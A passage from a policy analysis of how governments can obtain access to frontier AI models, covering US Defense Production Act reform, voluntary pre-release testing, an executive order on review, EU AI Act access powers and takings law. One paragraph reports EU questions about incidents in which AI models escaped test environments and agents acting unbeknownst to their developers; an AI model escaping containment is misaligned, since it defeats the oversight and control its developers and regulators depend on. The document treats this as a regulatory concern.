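The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. It would also limit the President's use of Title I to national emergencies he has declared, natural disasters he has declared under existing disaster law, and public health emergencies. At present he need only consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of 13 August. Unless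 both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The emergency requirement would make threats like Hegseth's somewhat harder to carry out, because an administration would have to cite a declared emergency that the order addressed. A disagreement over contract terms is not obviously an emergency. However, the President declares national emergencies himself, so a determined administration could probably meet the requirement. A related draft, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June as a possible amendment to the defence bill, would normally stop the government from controlling the general civilian distribution of a material for more than a year. The President could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that defence required it. This limit would not affect an order to one developer for its own model.

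H.R. 7688 would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. Before officials could use the Act to buy shares in a company, the bill would require them to report that the company could not raise the money privately "on commercially reasonable terms". The drafters evidently thought officials could carry out such a check before buying shares, but none of the bill's changes to Title I would require an offer before a compulsory order.

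### Threats that never become orders

A power to order access immediately may produce very few orders. Baker has observed that having an authority available can give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation. Rozenshtein thinks this may have been the point of Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February, since Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. A company that gives in signs a contract, so there is no order for a judge to review.

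Defenders of compulsion can reply that this is how a reserve power should work. The two sides reach an agreement, the government gets access sooner and nobody has to go to court. That argument is reasonable when everyone knows what the power covers. A developer threatened with an order for priority use, which the government certainly has the power to issue, would probably agree to sell on ordinary terms.

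A developer doesn't know whether an order to retrain its model or allow unrestricted use would be lawful. It may concede anyway, because defying the order could be a crime and a lawsuit could frighten investors. No court then resolves the question, so the next company faces the same uncertainty. This can continue for decades, which is partly why lawyers in 2026 were still guessing about the reach of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950. Anthropic refused to concede, but the Pentagon then chose a different penalty, so that dispute produced no ruling on Title I of the act either.

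An order has an advantage over an ultimatum because it specifies what the company must do and by when, and the company can challenge it in court. Supporters of immediate compulsion could fairly say that their approach, if officials followed it, would lead to more review than the February threats did.

More reporting to Congress would not fully solve the problem. H.R. 7688 would require each agency to list the actions it had taken under Title I since its last annual report. Hegseth's threat would probably not have appeared on that list, because he never took action under the Act.

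A legislature could keep the power to order access and limit bluffing by regulating threats to use it. An official who raised the possibility of an order during negotiations would have to do so in a letter that named the legal provision and the access the government would demand. The agency would send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress, and the developer could ask a judge for a quick ruling on whether such an order would be lawful. If no order followed within ten working days, the agency would have to withdraw the threat. Officials would lose some leverage, mainly when they threatened something a court would not allow.

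## The case for voluntary agreements only

Supporters of voluntary agreements only would give officials no power to order access to a model. A government that wanted to test or use a model would have to ask for access or pay for it. If the developer refused, the government would have to turn to a competitor or go without.

The best evidence supporters offer is that American developers have usually agreed to give the government access. OpenAI and Anthropic have let government testers examine their models since 2024, and three more companies followed in May 2026. If developers already cooperate, a power to compel them would gain the government little and may damage the relationship.

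An unwilling developer could do the most damage during testing. Officials can order a company to give them an account, but the company's engineers know best which tools to connect to the model and how long to let it work on a problem. An engineer who obeyed the order but volunteered nothing could leave testers believing that a dangerous model was harmless. The government has few people who would notice. Less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, according to Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, which cites his figure, also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year.

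Compulsion also leads to lawsuits. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon was still unresolved more than eight months after it began. A developer that has signed an agreement has much less to sue about, and testing can start on a date both sides chose.

Finally, compulsory rules may favour the largest companies. If every developer had to keep four employees ready to deal with inspectors, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a firm of forty people would lose a tenth of its staff. Kristian Stout warns of a bottleneck that only the best-funded incumbents can get through in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). But he was describing a voluntary review that might become compulsory over time, so his warning applies to badly designed agreements too.

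### A testing period that developers could decline

In early May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to powerful new models. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not impose such a system but didn't need to.

Ball and Frazier thought the Defense Production Act was a poor legal basis for vetting models before release. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to require model testing, in an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. Title VII of the Act lets officials gather information, for example by inspecting a company's records and property. Ball and Frazier read it as a way to find weak points in defence supply chains, which is very different from making a developer hand over a model for examination.

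One proposal is that a developer with a materially more capable model should let the Commerce Department's centre test it two or three weeks before general release. If the testers found that the model could break into the networks of small water utilities, they would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the legal test for using additional powers. If so, CISA could draw on an existing fund to help the utilities find and fix their weaknesses.

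Ball and Frazier thought the wide release of a model like Mythos would probably meet the test. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

Under the plan, developers need no permission to release a model. Ball and Frazier expected developers to accept it out of self-interest, because a company that skipped testing just before an election might be blamed if someone then hacked a county's voting systems. They also thought a short, definite testing period would help companies avoid something stricter. CISA would have to protect what it learned, or developers would stop sharing.

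The testing period of two or three weeks is rather short. It contains 10 to 15 working days, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 as the minimum for most evaluations. If testers found a serious problem on the twelfth working day, the utilities would have almost no time to act on it. Officials would then want the developer to delay the release, but Ball and Frazier's plan gives them no way to require it.

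### What CAISI and the developers agreed

The testing centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had begun as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements, and that from 2024 the centre evaluated their models before and after release.

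On 5 May 2026, the day Ball and Frazier published their proposal, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the voluntary agreements. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, and it made CAISI the industry's main contact for government testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

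The new agreements included models with reduced safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), the tests covered cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, and officials were not blocking releases. Neither the Examiner nor Tillipman specifies how many days the testers get, how deeply they may inspect a model or what happens if a company withdraws.

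The history of these agreements is a rough test of whether developers cooperate without a legal duty. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, Biden's order still required companies to share their safety test results, which may have encouraged them to sign. They kept cooperating after Trump revoked the order. This is good evidence for the voluntary approach, although both companies also wanted government customers and had reason to fear stricter rules.

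The government can change a voluntary arrangement as easily as a developer can. Ball and Frazier had wanted CAISI to rely on publicly disclosed evaluations. Tillipman cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Testing continued, but a developer could no longer point to a public assessment showing that its model had done well.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

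The president was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the draft's 90 days of government access to 14, but the signed order set the period at 30. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just enough to meet the EU code's minimum, while 14 days is ten working days.

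The order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create two things in consultation with other officials, one of which was a classified benchmarking process. This process tests how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks and sets a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. Because the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

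The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners that would get the model next. As Tillipman points out, the director may designate a model whether or not its developer asks. But even after designation, officials need the developer's agreement to access an unreleased model.

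Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many people took them to be a review before public release. The order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they can have the model to themselves. A developer could give a model to the government in March and to banks and power companies in April, then release it to the public in July or never. If a developer used a powerful model only within the company, there would be no release to count back from.

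Just Security regards the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing as a small concession, because the president could not have created a licensing requirement without a statute. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls or any agency from changing its contract terms.

The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept using a model after 30 days, the developer could not sue under the order and would need to rely on a signed agreement or some other law.

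### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The first prominent case under the new policy came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began that day with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news".

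*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

The White House disputed that description and said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman told CNBC afterwards that it had been "a very productive process" and that both sides would learn from it. His reported remark to staff is hard to reconcile with the White House's account, unless officials only looked at a list of names and OpenAI took the lack of an objection as approval. Either way, OpenAI had a product ready to sell and held it back at the government's request.

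The delay lasted only 13 days, but waiting to release a model is a much bigger concession than letting officials test it. A test takes some computing and a few engineers, while a delayed launch loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI also had no published standard for when the wait would end. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organizations had early access but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

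### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't require the framework to be classified. The official explained withholding the framework by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

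On 4 August officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited still did not know what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

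The framework may amount to a definite offer for the companies included in the discussions, which have seen what access the government wants and on what conditions, and can accept or decline. A small developer that has never read the framework can't make that choice. Just Security expects the largest developers to benefit because they helped design the process and can help decide who gets the best models early. That weakens the claim that voluntary agreements are easier on small companies than compulsory rules. A published rule, even a burdensome one, lets a start-up work out what it will have to do.

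OpenAI has since had the government review another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Altman confirmed this in September and acknowledged that the review wasn't mandatory. "But we of course did it," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

In mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These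 commitments cover how companies monitor their own models, so they don't replace the framework as a route to government access.

### Whether a developer can refuse

Critics on both left and right think the American arrangement is voluntary only in name. Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says it is in effect a licensing system, because the administration sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when a company may release it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

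One way the government can put pressure on developers is as a customer. Tillipman explains how an agency can turn a voluntary review into a requirement without any new law. Suppose two companies bid to supply an AI system, and only one has put its model through the review. The agency may rate that model as less risky and give its developer the contract. The other company has broken no rule, but after losing a few contracts it will probably volunteer. Later, the agency can exclude unreviewed models altogether. The federal programme for checking the security of cloud services developed in roughly this way. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical condition of selling to them, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

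The pressure can reach developers that never deal with the government directly. A contractor that builds a federal system on another company's model may have to pass the government's terms on to that company. Within days of the June order, a presidential memorandum also directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its AI policies, including contracts on which those firms were only subcontractors.

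Developers want governments as customers. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, published in September, OpenAI offered governments half-price usage and free licences that normally cost $15 per user per month. A company that gives such discounts probably values the relationship well beyond the revenue it currently brings in.

The government also has leverage because it can penalize companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. It very likely had, but the threat explains only part of what OpenAI did. The company had been letting the government test its models since 2024, and it endorsed the order within days, apparently before the export controls. Fear of a similar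 penalty better explains its decision to delay a launch.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that companies have bargained successfully. Industry objections helped shorten the government's period of access, and Tillipman observes that federal contractors regularly fight over terms even though they rarely walk away. Stout praises the order for not requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. Any large customer may also insist on inspecting a product before buying it without coercing the seller, as when a hospital refuses to install an untested scanner.

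That comparison works as long as the government responds to a refusal only by buying something else. A hospital can't stop the manufacturer from selling scanners to other customers. The US government can come close with an export control, and its supply-chain designation of Anthropic also frightened private customers. An agreement is therefore reasonably voluntary when a company risks only the contract being negotiated, but much less so when it risks its other business.

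Some changes would make refusal easier without giving officials the power to order access. De Mooy, who accepts pre-release review as reasonable, wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to name the law it was using, give written reasons and allow an appeal. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the testing standards and approve independent assessors, while the NSA supplied the secret details about threats. A developer could then predict what a review would involve before agreeing to one.

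These changes would still leave a developer exposed to retaliation from another part of the government. An official at CAISI can't promise what the Pentagon or the president will do. Congress could forbid agencies to penalize a company for declining a voluntary review, but still let them buy from someone else. Even then, the company would have to prove why officials had acted against it. Anthropic needed more than five months to get such a finding from Judge Lin, even with officials' own emails in the record.

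## The case for a standing legal duty to give access

A standing duty removes the risk of retaliation for declining a test, because the law requires every developer whose model meets its criteria to give officials access.

The best argument for a standing duty is that officials often can't show that a model is dangerous until they have tested it. If the law lets them compel a test only in an emergency, they must prove the danger first, and the developer has most of the evidence. Food inspectors visit every factory without waiting for customers to fall ill, so a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

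A general duty also makes companies less likely to lose business by cooperating. When testing is voluntary, a company that gives officials a month with its model may lose customers to a rival that gives them a week. If the law requires a month from both, neither can gain customers by giving officials less time.

Officials also have less need to make threats, because the law already sets out what a developer must do and the penalty for refusing. A legislature that writes the conditions before anyone knows which company will object first has less reason to design them against a company it dislikes.

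### From an information request to a fine

The European Union has gone furthest towards a standing legal duty to give access. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and places extra obligations on those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

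Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation developers must keep and any other information it needs to check their compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

*Article 92* governs access to the model itself. After consulting a board of member state representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two reasons, neither of which requires an emergency. The first is to check compliance, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so officials have to request information before they request the model. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and for this officials don't have to request information first.

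If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it where "necessary and appropriate".

Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but the article sets the same ceiling for refusal as for the other infringements it lists. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

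The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What an access decision can demand

The Commission added detailed procedural rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

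An access decision must specify the technical means, the parts of the model the Commission wants to examine, the conditions and the time limit. The access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but the Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. The rules list access through an API and access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. They don't set a minimum period for the developer to comply, but the Commission must consider the interests of everyone involved when it sets the deadline. A developer can ask for an extension if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons.

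The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. These checks are sensible, though they will shrink an already small pool of qualified people. Experts must declare their interests, keep the developer's secrets and maintain security protocols. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing them. The developer can object in writing to an expert it considers unqualified or biased, but it cannot veto the appointment.

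Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

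The rules provide no separate appeal against an access decision. A developer could presumably challenge one in the EU courts under the ordinary rules, but it would have to give access in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision. This is tolerable for testing through an API but not for handing over the weights.

The Commission may tell a developer to switch off any logging that could record what testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass. But developers also use logs to notice when a thief is using a tester's account. In its April response to the draft rules, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) called for better protection of model security, stronger rights of defence and more legal certainty. Its security concern is reasonable, and the Commission could address much of it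 by having an independent third party keep the logs sealed unless something went wrong.

### Whether the structured dialogue replaces an offer

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before taking any of these steps except a fine. Article 92 provides for this dialogue before an access request so that the office can learn about the developer's own tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk.

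The dialogue can partly substitute for a definite offer. Suppose the AI Office worries that a model could help someone design a pathogen. The developer might show results from tests it has already had biologists run on a version trained without refusals. The Office could then drop its request or ask only to repeat the two most worrying tests.

A dialogue under Article 93 can also end in something close to a contract. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers measures against that risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. However, these commitments cover measures to make the model safer, and the Act has no equivalent for agreeing the terms of access.

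In other respects the dialogue is much weaker than an offer. It is optional, and the developer can't insist on it. The AI Office doesn't have to propose terms, answer the developer's suggestions or continue the dialogue for any minimum time. None of these articles provides for paying the developer, so nobody discusses a price.

The access decision looks more like a definite offer, because it specifies the purpose, means, conditions and period. But the developer may not see those terms until they bind it, when it is too late to suggest a cheaper or safer way to run the same test.

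The Commission could fix this without giving developers a veto. It could send the developer a draft decision, allow five working days for a reply, and explain in the final version why any alternative would be inadequate. Its rules already allow something somewhat similar when it wants information in real time, as it may first invite the developer to propose other ways of sharing it.

### What the Commission has used so far

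The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, but by then it had been talking to developers informally for a year. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls these exchanges "technical compliance dialogues" and its "first tool of choice". It expects to use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient.

The European Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Those companies had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken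 part in the informal dialogues. The Commission compelled answers from them only after they had passed up a chance to cooperate, although the Act didn't require it to wait.

In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Unlike the English guidance on compulsory purchase, the AI Act has no check on whether officials are ready to use what they demand, so the Commission could in principle demand weights before it had anywhere safe to store them.

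On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, more information requests won't help much, and the Commission has good reason to examine the models directly. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations may follow. The Commission had apparently not yet ordered access to any model under Article 92.

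A lack of staff may be a bigger constraint than the law. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Five months to reach Mythos

European officials wanted access to Claude Mythos well before they had any power to demand it. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it, because it was so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute could test it, but no EU body could.

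In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Around the same time, OpenAI volunteered access to its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by then, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. If it hadn't, Anthropic had no definite request to accept or refuse, and the Commission caused some of the delay itself.

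In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. On 1 June the Commission confirmed that the talks had been productive, and CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reported that ENISA was expected to get the model once the two sides agreed terms. But Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Later that month the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable. The Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

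ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's proposal. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the wait to arguments over the type and scope of access and to the American restrictions. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

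Supporters of a standing duty can fairly point to that difference, because a regulator that depends on goodwill may wait a week for one company's model and five months for another's, and may then get an outdated version. Clubic presents the handover as an early application of the AI Act, whose powers had taken effect five weeks earlier, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" and didn't say whether its new powers had made a difference.

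However, an EU duty might not have secured access to Mythos much sooner. The AI Act can't override an American export control, so Anthropic could have faced an EU fine for obeying American law. An intentional refusal is grounds for a fine, but the Commission would have to consider proportionality, and it would be hard to defend fining a company for refusing access that its own government forbids it to give. Article 92 of the AI Act also gives the power of access to the Commission, for evaluating models. It would be a poor fit if ENISA, a separate agency, wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in European networks.

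### American reporting duties and bills

The United States came closest to a standing duty with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Its reporting requirements applied mainly to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models had performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

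Biden's order relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Officials may use that power only after someone with authority has defined the purpose and scope of the inquiry, and only if no government agency already has adequate data. They do not have to consult the company or offer it anything. The order required developers to report only the results of their own tests, so officials depended on the companies to choose good tests. Ball and Frazier's doubts about stretching Title VII would be more serious if an administration used it to examine the models themselves.

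A European-style duty would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

Two days after Trump's order of June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and private verification organisations supervised by the Commerce Department would audit them (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). The audits would be twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

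The draft would also write CAISI, the government's own testing centre, into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, somewhat more than the Institute for Progress thought it needed. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines, while large developers would have to report serious safety incidents. None of this clearly obliges a developer to open its model to CAISI. The private audit is compulsory, but it can consist largely of checking whether a company followed its own published plan.

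A developer that fears government misuse of its secrets may be more open with a private auditor. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI models for three years, and that provision drew much of the early opposition. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

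In July the transparency reports and the reliance on audits carried over into a narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go much further. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. They would have to give the department whatever it needed on request, possibly including source code, training data and weights, and could not release a model until they had complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not provide for a dialogue beforehand, even an optional one, so a developer would have less chance than in Europe to suggest a narrower test.

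### Testing a model and using it

A duty to allow tests would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon could already test Claude, but it wanted to use the model in ways the contract prohibited. Article 92 would not help a defence ministry either, because it allows access only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk.

Much of the argument for a standing duty to give access does not support requiring every frontier developer to supply the armed forces on fixed terms, because an army, unlike an inspector, can usually turn to another developer. A duty to supply would also force companies to take part in operations they object to, even when a competitor was willing to do the work. A more sensible option would be for Congress to decide which military uses of AI are lawful, as Rozenshtein suggests, and leave the Pentagon to find a supplier.

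Even for testing, a rule broad enough to cover every future case will usually allow more access than a given case needs. The Commission's list ranges from an API account to the model's weights, and the developer has to trust officials to choose the right level. A general duty also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. According to Christoph, the Commission has said that it will place more trust in developers that sign its code of practice, while those that don't, such as Meta, can expect more information requests. That may be a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it puts pressure on developers to sign a code that is supposed to be voluntary.

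An access law could limit this discretion by making API access the default. Officials who wanted more access would have to explain which question they couldn't answer through the API. They would normally inspect the weights on the developer's servers.

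## Whether compelled access is a taking of property, and what it would cost

The EU's AI Act lets officials examine a model without paying its developer. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the developer just compensation if such access were a taking of property. If it were regulation, the developer would usually bear the cost, as a restaurant does when an inspector visits its kitchen.

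Supporters of a standing duty would therefore like access to count as regulation rather than a taking. Those who would order access first and pay later can accept that it is a taking, but they need a way to set the price. Neither problem arises if an agency makes an offer and the developer agrees to it.

### Appropriation and regulation

American courts apply one rule when the government appropriates property and another when it restricts how owners may use it. An appropriation is a *per se* taking, meaning that it counts as a taking however little the owner loses. Courts judge restrictions under a test much more favorable to the government, weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

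The U.S. Supreme Court applied the first rule to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Federal rules required growers to hand over part of their crop in some years, including 47% in 2002–03. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus just over $200,000 for disobedience. The Court held that the government must pay for goods it takes, as it must for land. A limit on sales might have cost the growers as much without being a taking. By the same logic, the June directive on Claude Fable 5 could have cost Anthropic more than a month of compelled testing would have, without giving it a claim to payment.

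Temporary rights of entry can also be takings, as the Court held in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices called this a taking, although the organisers removed nothing and left each day. In their view, the limited hours would only reduce the compensation. The three dissenters would have treated the rule as a regulation and weighed the *Penn Central* factors.

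The majority said the government need not pay for some kinds of entry. Officials may enter to avert an imminent public disaster or to carry out a lawful search, because owners never had a right to keep them out. The government may also make access a condition of a permit, licence or registration, if the condition is closely connected to the reason for requiring the permit and roughly proportionate to the effects of what the owner wants to do. The Court expected ordinary health and safety inspections to pass this test, and gave inspections of pesticides, medicines and nuclear material as examples.

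Sachs (2021) argues in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* that the Cedar Point decision is internally inconsistent. Inspectors and union organisers both enter private property under a standing legal right, and the main difference is that the owner gets a permit in exchange for allowing inspections.

### Secrets that officials promise to keep

Model weights are more like a secret formula than like land or physical goods. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), trade secret law is often the only legal protection AI developers have for their work. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property.

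Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of such data and use it when considering rivals' applications. Whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Data submitted | What the law said at the time | Result |
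|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the agency could use or publish the data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential and not use them for rivals | A taking, unless arbitration gave Monsanto adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Rivals could benefit after ten years, and the agency could publish much of the data at any time | No taking |

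From 1978, companies knew the terms when they chose to submit data in return for permission to sell, and the Court thought this could "hardly be called a taking". It also thought Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting secrecy before 1972, because the law had not promised it. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the pre-1972 data. She thought publishing them would be a taking, but wanted the trial court to find out more about what Monsanto had expected before deciding whether using them inside the government would be one too.

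The majority in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because rivals don't have it, so disclosure or use by others destroys the property even if the owner can still use the information. A developer could make the same argument if a government copied its model, even though it could still sell the model. But Monsanto's rivals stood to gain from its data, whereas a ministry that kept a copy of the weights locked away would not be competing with the developer, so a court might find that the developer had lost much less than Monsanto.

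An order can be lawful even if the access it compels is a taking. The Court held that Monsanto could sue the government for money under the Tucker Act, a general statute for such claims, and that the trial court should not have blocked the EPA. A developer that wants to stop an order rather than be compensated for it needs another objection, such as a lack of legal authority.

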